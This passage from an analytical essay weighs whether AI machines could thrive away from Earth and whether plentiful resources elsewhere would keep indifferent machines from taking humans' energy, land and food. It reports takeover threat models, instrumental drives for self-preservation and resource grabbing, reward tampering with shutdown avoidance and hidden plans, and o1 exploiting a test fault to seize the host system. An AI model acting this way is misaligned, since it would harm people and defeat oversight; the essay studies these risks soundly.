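Computers in orbit would still need replacements from Earth. A technician on the ground can replace a failed chip in a few minutes, but nobody can do that in orbit, so the simplest solution in Google's design is to launch spares along with the rest. Musk's satellites will also wear out, although he told employees that they would have "no ongoing operational or maintenance needs". At his ratio of mass to power, an average Starmind satellite would weigh about 1.75 tons. If the satellites lasted five years, as Starlink satellites do, SpaceX would have to replace 200,000 of them every year to keep the number steady. It would have to launch 350,000 tons a year, which would take nearly five Starship flights a day. If the flights stopped, most of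 the constellation would stop working within a few years.

People have interests in low orbit too. Amazon, the satellite company Viasat and the American Astronomical Society asked the government to refuse SpaceX its licence, according to Live Trading News.

### Getting rid of the heat

Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, which is hard to remove in space. On Earth, air or water carries it away, but a vacuum is an excellent insulator, which is why a thermos flask has one between its walls. *Revolutionizing Wireless Communications with Space Data Centers* (2026) explains that in orbit, large panels have to radiate the heat away as infrared light.

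The amount of heat that each square metre of panel sheds is

*q* = *εσT*⁴,

where *T* is the panel's temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), *σ* is a constant of nature equal to 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and *ε* is the emissivity, which measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect emitter. For a panel at 300 K, or 27 °C, with an emissivity of 0.9, this gives 413 watts per square metre on each side. A data centre that uses one gigawatt, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, would need 2.4 square kilometres of radiator if only one side faced open space, or 1.2 if both did.

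The panel also takes in heat. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) subtracts three sources of it: direct sunlight, sunlight that Earth reflects, and Earth's own infrared glow. Direct sunlight matters most. A panel that faces the Sun and absorbs a fifth of the light takes in 272 watts per square metre. It can then get rid of only 141 watts of the computers' heat per square metre, so the one-sided radiator grows from 2.4 to about 7 square kilometres. SpaceX plans to avoid this by keeping its radiators edge-on to the Sun.

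Running the panels hotter also saves area, because the heat they shed rises with the fourth power of their temperature. New Atlas gives each Starmind satellite 110 square metres of double-sided radiator. If both faces count in full, the panels would have to run at about 80 °C to shed the average 175 kilowatts, not counting any heat they absorb. That is plausible, and *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) also has its electronics running at about 80 °C. At the peak load of 250 kilowatts, the panels would have to reach about 113 °C, which is uncomfortably hot for chips, so presumably the peaks will be short or the design will change.

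Cooling does not rule out data centres in space, though critics sometimes say it does. It makes the satellites bigger and heavier, and therefore more expensive to launch. On the Google team's assumptions about solar cells, a one-gigawatt data centre would need about 3.7 square kilometres of them, three times the area of the double-sided, room-temperature radiator required to cool it. Anyone who can build the power supply can probably build the cooling. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes putting the solar cells, chips and radiator on a single panel.

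### Why cold places attract computation in theory

Svedic liked polar cold because it would help with cooling, but physics offers a deeper reason for machines to seek out cold. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer which erases one bit of information must give off at least

*kT* ln 2

of heat, where *T* is the temperature again, *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.69. This minimum is the Landauer limit. It comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. In deep space, where the faint afterglow of the Big Bang has a temperature of 2.7 K, it is about 110 times smaller. A perfect computer could therefore erase 110 times as many bits there with the same energy.

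Running a computer cold saves energy overall only if its surroundings are cold too. On Earth, even a perfect refrigerator would use as much energy pumping heat from the computer into its warm surroundings as the computer saved. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković suggested in 2017 that advanced civilisations might sleep for an immense time until the universe had cooled further, and do most of their computing then.

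The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, falls with temperature, but today's chips use far too much energy for this to matter. Nvidia's design for a 100-megawatt data centre, which Live Trading News quotes, performs about 2 × 10²¹ simple arithmetic operations per second, so each operation uses 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules. Even if every operation erased a hundred bits, the Landauer limit at room temperature would be about 170,000 times lower. Nearly all the energy goes into switching transistors and moving data along wires, and the energy needed for these does not fall in proportion to temperature.

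Cold surroundings reduce the energy needed to cool the chips, but the saving is limited. In the American data centres that Google used for comparison, cooling and other overheads add between 9 and 40 per cent to the energy the computers use, so moving to the South Pole could save no more than that.

Even an ideal computer would run more slowly in the cold with the same radiator area. A radiator at 30 K sheds one ten-thousandth as much heat per square metre as one at 300 K. The computer would get ten times as many operations out of each joule, so each square metre of radiator would support only a thousandth as much computing. Cold places also usually get little sunlight. At Ceres, the largest object in the asteroid belt, sunlight is about an eighth as strong as at Earth. A machine with plenty of time and no rivals might accept these limits. A machine that needed to work quickly would do better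 near the Sun, and Schmidhuber's guess that machines might begin with Mercury makes more sense than Svedic's preference for the cold.

### Computers under the sea

Water takes heat away much more easily than a vacuum does. In June 2018, as part of a research programme called Project Natick, Microsoft lowered a steel cylinder with 864 servers onto the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, about 35 metres down. Pipes carried seawater through radiators on the backs of the server racks, a cable from the shore supplied power, and the cylinder was filled with dry nitrogen instead of air. Nobody touched the servers for two years. When Microsoft hauled the cylinder up in 2020, it reported that the servers had failed at one-eighth the rate of a similar group on land. Its engineers suspected this was because nitrogen caused less corrosion than oxygen would have and nobody was there to bump into things.

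This supports the view of Svedic and Marginally Clever Robots that air and damp are bad for computers. But it isn't much of a reason to put computers in the sea, because a sealed room full of nitrogen would offer the same benefits on land. Microsoft said in 2024 that it was not building any more underwater data centres.

Chinese companies have gone further. Highlander sank its first commercial module off the island of Hainan in 2023. In 2025 developers finished the first stage of another project off Shanghai, which gets most of its power from offshore wind. They plan to expand it to 24 megawatts. It is designed so that cooling and other overheads add no more than 15 per cent to the computers' own power consumption. That is better than many data centres on land, but the overhead is only 9 per cent at the best of them.

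For now, these projects are in shallow coastal waters that people also want for fishing, shipping and wind farms. Salt water corrodes metal, and barnacles and algae grow over the surfaces meant to shed heat. To repair a server, a crew has to wait for calm weather and bring up the entire vessel. At 35 metres, the water presses on the hull with about three and a half times atmospheric pressure. At the ocean's average depth of about 3,700 metres, the pressure would be more than a hundred times as strong. The deep sea also has no sunlight, so machines there would need a cable to the surface, a nuclear reactor or some way to use the heat of volcanic vents.

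### Virtual worlds run on real machines

Machines that withdrew into computer networks, like the mind that World of Weird Things imagined, would still need physical computers. Almost all of today's computers are in buildings on land and take power from the same grids as houses and hospitals. A program with the goal of keeping itself running would have a stake in who controls its building, the power station and the supply of new chips.

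In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter distinguished two ways in which a society of intelligent programs could grow. In an inward explosion, the programs turn a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers. People on the outside would soon be unable to follow what was happening, but they could watch it safely. In an outward explosion, the computers do not improve, but the programs turn more and more matter into them. Humans would then have to compete for resources against opponents cleverer than themselves. Hutter thought their only option would probably be to flee, and that the expansion would eventually catch up with them.

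A virtual world is harmless to its neighbours only if it grows inwards, and it may not stay that way. Hutter uses "computronium" to mean the best possible computer that can be made from a given amount of matter. Once the programs had reached that limit, they could gain more computing power only by expanding outwards. Even before then, the world might need more electricity without using more matter, because better chips often draw more than the ones they replace, although they do more with it.

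Hutter observed in 2012 that computing was growing in both directions at once, and it still is. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues report that Google cut the energy its Gemini model needs for a query by a factor of 33 in one year. Demand for AI grew even faster, so the industry's total energy use rose. This often happens when something becomes cheaper to use, so efficiency alone may not stop machines from expanding.

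Hutter also remarked that expansion usually follows the path of least resistance, and that the outward paths left to humans, the deep sea and space, are expensive. He was explaining why people spend more time exploring virtual worlds, but the point applies to machines too. The next data centre will go in a field beside an existing power station as long as that is cheaper than putting it in orbit.

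### Operating somewhere and surviving there

People live at the South Pole year-round, but only because aircraft bring them food and fuel. Ecologists would not count the pole as part of the human niche, because a population there could not persist without outside supplies. The same test applies to machines. Computers can operate in orbit or on the seabed, but they cannot yet maintain or reproduce themselves there or anywhere else without human help.

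Chip factories are the hardest thing to do without. The most advanced chips depend on lithography machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. Each one weighs well over 100 tons and has around 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. A chip factory also needs extremely pure silicon crystals, hundreds of chemicals, steady power and engineers who can fix problems. It depends in turn on the mines, refineries, ports and power plants that provide these supplies.

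Robots already do some of this work. The Japanese company FANUC has used robots to build other robots since 2001, for up to 30 days at a time without supervision. But nearly all factories still need people to load the machines, take out finished parts and deal with breakdowns. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), expect advanced AI to direct human workers at first, then run fully automated factories as robots improve. If they are right, even a very capable AI would depend on human workers for some time, which would give it a strong reason not to harm them but also a strong interest in what they did.

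NASA examined self-sufficiency at a 1980 summer study. *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), a chapter of the resulting report, describes a 100-ton "seed" that would land on the Moon. Four Apollo missions could have delivered about that much. Robots would pave a disc 120 metres across and roof it with solar cells. Others would dig up lunar soil, and chemical plants would separate it into useful materials. Further machines would make these into parts and assemble them into more machines. After a year of unpacking, the factory would build 100 tons of its own components every year, enough for a complete copy.

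The engineers called a system "closed" if it could supply everything it needed to copy itself, including parts, materials, energy and the information to control the work. They found no law of nature that rules out full closure, and pointed out that the world's industry as a whole already makes all its own machines, though with human labour. But studies of manufacturing in space had concluded that factories could make only 90 to 96 per cent of what they needed. The rest, nicknamed "vitamin parts", would come from Earth and would include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

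The last few per cent are hard because of rare elements. The study calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of product. Reaching 90 per cent closure took between 2 and 14 kilograms. Full closure took 45 kilograms for a factory designed to use only 18 chemical elements, and almost 3,000 for one that used the same 84 elements as American industry. Machines could therefore become independent more easily if they gave up most of the materials that make modern technology so good. The engineers admitted that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be, and this is still unknown.

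Importing even 4 per cent of the machinery from Earth becomes a heavy burden as the factories multiply. If each factory copies itself every year, there are 512 after ten working years, producing 51,200 tons of machinery a year. Four per cent of that is about 2,000 tons. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) estimates that landing one ton near the Moon's poles means launching about four tons into low orbit, so the imports would require launching about 8,000 tons a year. Ten years later, the annual launch mass would be more than 8 million tons.

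In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (2016, first appeared in 2013), Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues propose starting small, by landing about 8 tons of equipment on the Moon and using it to make cruder machines out of poor lunar metal. Each generation of machines would then build a better one, going from roughly the technology of the 1700s to that of today within a few decades. People on Earth would control the robots remotely until the robots could work alone. In their model, lunar industry becomes independent after about 20 years and 12 to 41 tons of cargo. After that it could spread to the asteroid belt and, within a few more decades, grow to millions of times the size of American industry.

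This is the best case anyone has made for the premise that machines could sustain themselves away from Earth, and its arithmetic seems sound. When Metzger and colleagues ran the model without local chip production, the cargo from Earth grew exponentially, and within a few decades even chips, which weigh almost nothing, became too expensive to launch. The plan therefore depends on making chips on the Moon by the fifth generation. The study relies on a forecast that robots will in time build lithography machines there "as easily as human workers build them on Earth", but the model does not show that they will. It also leaves out the cost of inventing the technology and paying the remote operators. The 3D printers of the time were so slow that one generation might have taken ten years to build the next.

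Housing AI in these machines poses a further problem. Metzger and colleagues accept that the first lunar chips would be much cruder than those from Earth, which matters little for a digging robot. The engineer Alex Ellery's *Are self replicating machines feasible* treats nearly complete closure as the most critical condition for self-replication. Ellery has also suggested that lunar machines could use the vacuum tubes found in early radios, which are simpler to make than chips. A digger could perhaps run on vacuum tubes, but a superintelligence could not, because it needs huge numbers of the components that all these studies find hardest to produce away from Earth.

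A superintelligence might solve problems that human engineers cannot, such as finding a simpler way to make good chips or designing computers that use none of today's methods. Nothing in physics rules this out, so the premise could come true in the long run. But the machines would have to do the research, build the first robots and launch the first cargo from Earth, using Earth's industry.

### What AI already takes from people

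Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to an International Energy Agency estimate cited by Live Trading News. That is an average of 55 gigawatts, or about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. AI accounts for only part of this use, but it is the main reason the agency expects the total to reach about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030.

Worldwide, these amounts are modest. If solar farms supplied all 55 gigawatts at a typical 10 watts per square metre of land, they would cover about 5,500 square kilometres, roughly a ten-thousandth of the world's farmland. But data centres cluster, so a small share of the world's electricity can be a large share of one region's. Data centres in Ireland used 22 per cent of its metered electricity in 2024, according to its Central Statistics Office. On the largest American grid, which serves 13 states and Washington, the price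 of guaranteed generating capacity rose ninefold for the year that began in June 2025. The grid's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost to data centres, and households pay part of that in their bills.

Disputes over water are more local still. The city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to stop a newspaper from learning how much water Google's data centres there used. The city gave in at the end of 2022, and the figures showed that the data centres had used more than a quarter of its supply the previous year. Operators can use less water by cooling with air or sealed circuits of liquid, though this often takes more electricity. People also fight over land use, and New Atlas lists permits, environmental studies and local opposition among the problems SpaceX hopes to avoid by moving into orbit. In Memphis, xAI ran gas turbines to power its Colossus data centre, and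 in 2025 civil rights campaigners threatened to sue over the air pollution.

People and AI also need the same chips. In December 2025 Micron, one of the three companies that make most of the world's computer memory, announced that it would stop selling memory under its consumer brand, Crucial, in order to supply AI data centres. The price of memory for ordinary computers and phones had already begun to rise.

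These are all disputes among people. No AI system decided to take water from The Dalles, and courts, regulators and voters can still settle the matter. But the disputes show that the premise that machines and people have different needs is false for today's machines. Computers use the same power lines, reservoirs and factories as people, and money decides much of who gets what, which is a small-scale form of displacement.

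The timetable weakens the separate-habitats argument. The International Energy Agency forecasts that data centres will nearly double their electricity use by 2030. SpaceX has until 2040 to complete its constellation, and would still have to build the satellites on the ground. Metzger and colleagues allow 20 years for lunar industry, counted from a first landing of equipment that nobody has scheduled. Faster progress in AI could bring the later dates forward, but it would also increase demand for power and chips on Earth. So any machines that eventually leave will first compete with humans for the same supplies for years, perhaps decades.

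## Whether plenty elsewhere would stop machines taking what humans need

Suppose the machines get through the years of sharing our power lines and reservoirs, and end up with factories on Mercury and solar collectors in space. The separate-habitats argument then depends on its fifth premise, that machines with their own supplies would leave our habitat alone. This premise has to hold even for a machine that doesn't care whether humans live or die. If peace required the machine to care about us, its makers would still have to give it the right goals, and the argument was attractive because it seemed to make that unnecessary.

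### Sunlight and 77 dollars

Some "effective accelerationists", who want AI development to go as fast as possible, say superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. The best-known reply is *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that builds a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical shell or swarm of collectors that captures most of a star's light. It could leave a hole for Earth, at the cost of the one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light that Earth catches. That share is the area of Earth's disc, π*R*², divided by the area of the sphere over which sunlight has spread at Earth's distance *d*, which is 4π*d*²:

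*R*²/4*d*² = (6.37 × 10⁶ m)² / (4 × (1.496 × 10¹¹ m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

Yudkowsky argues that an indifferent machine has no reason to give up even the tiny amount that optimists say it would never miss, because it would still lose something. He compares the machine to Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury goods group LVMH, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. The same fraction of that fortune is $77, which Arnault won't send you even though he could easily afford to.

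Yudkowsky intends the comparison narrowly. He doesn't claim that Arnault never does any good, and he agrees that Arnault might spend $77 on an expensive cookie. But he thinks Arnault would buy it because he wanted it, and that having $170 billion explains very little of the decision. The comparison also isn't meant to show that a superintelligence would not care about us, which he thinks needs a separate argument. If a machine did care, the size of the solar system would hardly matter, because keeping humans alive takes relatively little energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, less than a hundred-thousandth of the sunlight Earth absorbs.

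Unlike billionaires, who ignore begging letters partly because they get so many, a superintelligence would have only one Earth to consider. But this removes only one reason for refusing, and the machine would still need a reason to leave humans what they need. That the sacrifice would be small matters a great deal if the machine cares about humans even slightly or can get something in return, but not if it is wholly indifferent to them and has nothing to gain.

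### Why a machine could use both

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the institute, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a machine doesn't have to choose between Earth's energy and the Sun's. He says it will harvest Earth's living things if they yield more energy than it spends harvesting them, whatever else it is doing elsewhere. He is responding to the common question of why a machine would bother with Earth when the Sun has so much more energy.

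*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) estimates that the living matter on an average square metre of land holds roughly 10⁸ joules of chemical energy, about ten times what sunlight delivers there in a day. Over all the world's land, that is 1.5 × 10²² joules, or about 25 years of humanity's present energy use. This would be valuable fuel for a machine just starting out. A machine with a finished Dyson sphere would collect as much every 40 millionths of a second, and would burn the forests only if doing so took almost no effort. The motive to take this energy is therefore strongest early on, before the machine has many resources elsewhere.

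Soares adds that once the machine had enclosed the Sun, anything it had not burned would freeze. But Earth might stay warm, because the collectors would have to give off the energy they used as heat. If they formed a sphere inside Earth's orbit and gave off this heat evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much energy as before. Crops would still die, because the energy would arrive as infrared light, which they cannot use.

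### Why different goals lead to the same resources

All this assumes that the machine would seek more energy. The usual reason for expecting this is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals will seek the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any sufficiently capable AI system would have "basic AI drives". It would try to keep itself running, because it could not pursue its goal once switched off. It would resist changes to its goal, because a later version with another goal would work for something else. And it would gather resources and computing power, because these help with nearly any goal.

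Bostrom generalized this in 2012, arguing that certain means improve the chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) contrasts this with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. If both are right, we may have no idea what a superintelligence will ultimately want, but we can still predict some of the means it will pursue. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare this to playing against a very strong chess program, where you can be fairly sure that you will lose even though you cannot predict the program's next move.

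The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave the extreme example of a machine that might turn Earth into computers to help it prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. Those computers would use matter and energy that people also need, even though a mathematical proof seems to have almost nothing to do with human needs.

A machine that can use energy in many forms may have a use for farmland, even though it doesn't need food. This weakens Svedic's claim that machines and humans need different things.

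An indifferent machine might still have a reason not to take what humans need if it depended on human partners. *AGI Safety Literature Review* mentions a related case, in which an agent might benefit from changing its own goals so that it always honoured contracts, since its goals can affect how others treat it.

### A model of an indifferent machine

Benson-Tilsen and Soares put the argument into mathematics, partly to answer the physicist Frank Tipler, who had claimed that resources are so abundant that powerful machines will simply leave us alone. They imagine a universe divided into *n* regions. At each step, an agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one. An action may use resources up, produce new ones, or change the state of the region. The agent cares only about how things stand at the end, and it adds up the value of the regions:

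*U* = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ),

where *s*ᵢ is the final state of region *i* and *U*ᵢ is the value the agent puts on it. The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's term is the same whatever happens there.

The first theorem concerns an agent that is indifferent to the region where humans live, called *h*. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for a region that returns all the resources it uses and produces extra, as a solar panel eventually does with energy. If *h* offers a cheap lunch that is compatible with one of the agent's best overall plans, then at least one best plan takes resources from *h*. The agent may take them, but it might do just as well without them.

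The second theorem is stronger. Let *u* be the highest total the agent can reach without anything from *h*. If a cheap lunch in *h* would let it do better than *u*, every best plan takes resources from *h*. The third theorem covers an agent that does care about *h*. Let Δ*u* be the difference in value, to the agent, between the best and worst states of *h*. The agent still takes the resources if they would raise its total elsewhere above *u* + Δ*u*.

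In a toy example called the Bit Universe, each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit, which gives it one unit of energy and ruins that bit for good, and it can use one unit to turn a 0 into a 1.

Suppose the agent cares about a region that reads 0000, and humans live in another region that reads 0101, the pattern they prefer. If the agent leaves the humans alone, it has to burn two of its own bits to turn the other two into 1s, so it scores 2. If it burns all four human bits, it can turn its own region into 1111 and score 4. The agent therefore destroys the pattern 0101, even though it has nothing against it. The humans might not be safe even if the agent valued their region too, because it would want 1s there and might turn 0101 into 1111.

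The second theorem no longer applies if we add a third region, an uninhabited asteroid with four bits that the agent does not care about. The agent can burn those bits, make its own region 1111 and reach the highest possible score without touching the humans, so taking resources from *h* would gain it nothing. In this universe Tipler and Svedic are nearly right. But burning the human bits as well would do the agent no harm, so even a slight use for more energy would lead it to burn them, and even a slight difficulty in reaching them would lead it to leave them alone.

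Plenty elsewhere therefore protects humans from an indifferent machine in two cases. Either the machine can fully achieve its goal with resources from elsewhere, or taking Earth's resources would use up more than it gained. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think the second case is implausible, given how easily humans get more out of Earth than they put in. They accept that it may be easier to cool computers in space or collect sunlight in the asteroid belt, but say that this doesn't make Earth worthless.

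The model is very simple, by the paper's own account. Its agent always finds the best plan, which no real system can do, and it does not properly handle rivals of similar strength. The model applies best to a machine so powerful that overcoming human resistance would take hardly any extra resources.

### How much the theorems prove

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, finds results like these much less alarming. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he writes that we already knew a machine that cared nothing for humans would not treat them well, just as he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. He doubts that this tells us much about AI systems in general. In the Bit Universe, somebody has to decide how much the agent values each region, and designers could give the human region a high value, so that the agent would bring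 resources into it. Designers could also cap the total value the agent can gain, or make it averse to risk, so that it had less reason to sacrifice one region for another.

Thorstad (2026) also argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even if power would help with most goals, it doesn't follow that most agents will pursue it, still less that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more favourable to instrumental convergence but reaches a related conclusion. It finds that, in a formal sense, agents with many different goals have reason to seek power, but that in many situations this isn't enough to predict which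 option an agent will choose.

To show that machines might acquire scruples fairly easily, Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave good moral reasons. This is evidence that language models learn what people consider wrong, but much weaker evidence about what a far more capable system would do after long training to get results.

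Thorstad makes good objections to the claim that AI will probably disempower us, but they don't support the fifth premise. He leaves the bank alone because of his scruples, not because he has plenty of money elsewhere. If designers can reliably give machines such scruples, it hardly matters where the machines live.

### An agent that wants only its reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a machine would not necessarily be harmless even if it wanted nothing from the outside world. Smith's contented AI, for instance, might be satisfied with a pleasant signal inside its own computer.

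An idealised reinforcement learning agent learns which actions bring it rewards and chooses those that will bring the most in future. If its makers want people to be happy, they might send it a reward whenever a camera detects a smile. The agent could then conclude either that people smiling brings the reward, or that the camera registering a smile does. Its experience fits both explanations, because the two have always happened together. A clever enough agent would test them, for example by gluing a photograph of a smiling face to the lens, an illustration used in the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*. The rewards would keep coming, and the agent would no longer need real smiles.

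From then on, its only goal would be to prevent interruptions, such as somebody taking the photograph away or a comet hitting the camera. Michael Cohen, the lead author, told the university that the agent always could, and would, use more energy to protect its sensors better. He and his colleagues conclude that, on certain assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete humans for energy and leave none for growing food.

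A machine with a capped reward could still have an unlimited appetite for energy. Suppose it can get at most one unit of reward a day, and the chance of a permanent interruption on any day is *q*. It can expect about 1/*q* units in total, which is a million if *q* is one in a million. Spending enough energy on defences to halve *q* would raise that to two million. The machine can go on halving *q* for as long as it can find better defences.

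The result changes if the machine gives less weight to the distant future. Suppose it values each day's reward 0.01 per cent less than the previous day's. Its expected total is then about 9,901 units when *q* is one in a million, and halving *q* raises this only to about 9,950. A machine indifferent to humans would still take the extra half a per cent if it lost nothing and risked nothing by doing so, but any real loss or risk could easily outweigh the gain.

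Cohen and colleagues discuss this kind of short-sightedness as one of several possible remedies. Engineers could also train a system to imitate people instead of seeking rewards, or build a "quantilizer", which picks at random from the better actions available rather than always taking the best. They could make the agent averse to risk, or have it infer what people want from how they behave. Cohen and colleagues have concerns about all of these.

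Some critics reject the starting point, arguing that training a system with rewards does not necessarily make it want rewards. A person might refuse a drug because they know it would feel wonderful and so change what they care about. Likewise, an AI might learn to value the things its makers rewarded and have no interest in the reward signal. This objection seems right, since nobody has shown that advanced systems will care about reward itself. But the argument would still apply to any system that did plan to maximise its reward, whatever its reason. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that such a system could be dangerous before it had tampered with anything, because the prospect of controlling its own reward later would already give it a reason to avoid shutdown and hide its plans.

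The argument also works only for a very strong agent. If a weaker agent starved eight billion people, it would give them a reason to fight back, and almost nothing else it could do would put its camera at greater risk.

### Heat long before a Dyson sphere

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent's actions in one region affect other regions only through the resources it gains or spends. Real regions are less separate, because heat and smoke cross borders. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, commented on Soares's essay that the by-products of rapid industrialisation are a more plausible and much more important danger than a Dyson sphere.

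Waste heat is the hardest by-product to avoid, since almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and radiates the same amount back into space. If machines released another 10 per cent on the ground, the planet would warm until it radiated 10 per cent more. Like the satellites' cooling panels, it radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. Seen from space, that temperature averages about 255 K, so the warming would be

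255 × (1.1^¼ − 1) ≈ 6 °C.

This leaves out feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground that absorbs more sunlight. The actual warming would very likely be larger.

Ten per cent of the sunlight that Earth absorbs is 1.2 × 10¹⁶ watts, some 600 times as much energy as humanity uses now. Energy use would reach that level after only about nine doublings. If it grew by 2 per cent a year, that would take more than 300 years. If machine industry started from today's human level and doubled its energy use every year, as NASA's lunar factory was meant to double, it would take just over nine years.

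Collecting all the Sun's light with a Dyson sphere would take about 44 doublings. Machines that kept expanding on Earth could therefore ruin the climate for humans some 35 doublings before they completed the sphere.

Nuclear reactors and power beamed down from space add heat in this way, but solar panels on the ground add little because they mostly use sunlight that Earth would have absorbed anyway. However, solar farms take up land. At a typical 10 watts per square metre, covering every continent with them would supply only about 75 times humanity's present energy use and leave no land for growing food.

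Waste heat also gives the machines a reason to leave, since a planet can only get rid of so much, and this supports the separate-habitats argument in the long run. But six extra degrees would be a disaster for farmers and at most a nuisance for chips that can run at 80 °C. A machine indifferent to people would move its factories when that suited production. From the machines' side, this would be displacement rather than war, though people might well resist it by force.

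### Machines that want only so much

The argument so far assumes a machine that can always use more resources, but many possible AI systems would have limited needs. A system with the goal of running one city's trains needs a fixed amount of electricity, and once it has enough, it has no reason to collect more energy from the Sun.

Yudkowsky's simplest answer is that companies would keep building AIs even if some of them left humans alone. If OpenAI made an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped there, Meta or some other company would carry on. Similarly, he says, some people retire after earning a million dollars, but others, like Elon Musk, keep going.

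He also thinks that training a system to solve harder problems makes it more tenacious. His example is OpenAI's o1, which took a test that involved breaking into a program on another computer. The program had not started because of a fault in the test. o1 scanned the network, found a second fault that gave it control over the system running the test, started the program, and made it output the secret text that o1 was supposed to steal.

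The episode shows that o1 would go to unexpected lengths to finish its task, but the task had an end. Once o1 had the text, taking over more computers would have achieved nothing further. Companies have reason to build AI that works hard, but customers mostly want hard work on jobs that end. Tenacity becomes a danger to our habitat if the job has no natural end, such as making as much money as possible, or if the system tries to be ever more certain that it has finished. For example, a machine that has made exactly a million paperclips could keep building computers to check the count.

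Another of Yudkowsky's answers is that an AI that accepts any good enough plan might build a second AI that pursues the same goal without limit. That plan would probably be good enough, and it might take the least effort. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make the same point. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to make an AI safe just by lowering its targets. But it shows only that the first AI could choose such a plan, not that it would, since many harmless plans would also be good enough. Designers could also limit the resources that the AI and anything it builds may use, though nobody yet knows how to enforce such a limit on a system cleverer than its designers.

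Yudkowsky also argues that training could leave an AI with a hundred different wants, and that a single unlimited one would be enough to make it enclose the Sun. This is true if the AI is otherwise indifferent to what happens to Earth. But if it also cares even weakly about the people there, that could easily outweigh losing the Sun's light that reaches Earth, which is about half a billionth of the total.

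Even if every machine had modest wants, their total energy use could be large, because software is easy to copy and a limit on each system doesn't limit how many there are. If each used five gigawatts, 2.4 million of them on Earth would produce enough extra heat to warm the planet by 6 °C.

The answer about replacement is the strongest, because it depends on how companies behave rather than on guesses about how machines will think. It requires only that developers keep building until one of them makes a greedy AI, and that this AI is strong enough to get its way. People could do something about this, since companies' behavior can be changed. Yudkowsky proposes an international treaty to shut down the development of superintelligence everywhere.

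## What it would cost machines to spare humans, and why they might pay

A machine that cares nothing for humans has no reason to leave them their farmland, however much it owns elsewhere. But hardly anyone can be sure that machines won't care about humans at all. Paul Christiano, who worries more about the by-products of industry than about a Dyson sphere, in effect repairs the separate-habitats argument. A machine with plenty of resources elsewhere would still need a motive to spare us, but it would give up so little by doing so that a very weak motive might be enough.

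### The price in galaxies

In a reply to Soares under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that killing humans would add between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion to the resources an AI could eventually get. Most of the gain would come from speed. Building as fast as possible would wreck the climate, so machines that kept Earth fit for people would have to build more slowly for a while. He guessed that this would delay them by "more like a month than a year". The energy in the forests was negligible by comparison.

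A month matters to a machine with billions of years ahead of it because the universe is expanding. Distant galaxies are moving away from us, and every year some of them pass beyond the reach of anything that sets out from here. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, works out how many. On the standard model of cosmology, something that left today at the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. That region contains about 20 billion galaxies, and its radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Since volume grows with the cube of the radius, the share lost in a year is

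3 × 1 / (16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord puts at roughly three galaxies. A month's delay would therefore cost one part in 66 billion, or about a quarter of a galaxy.

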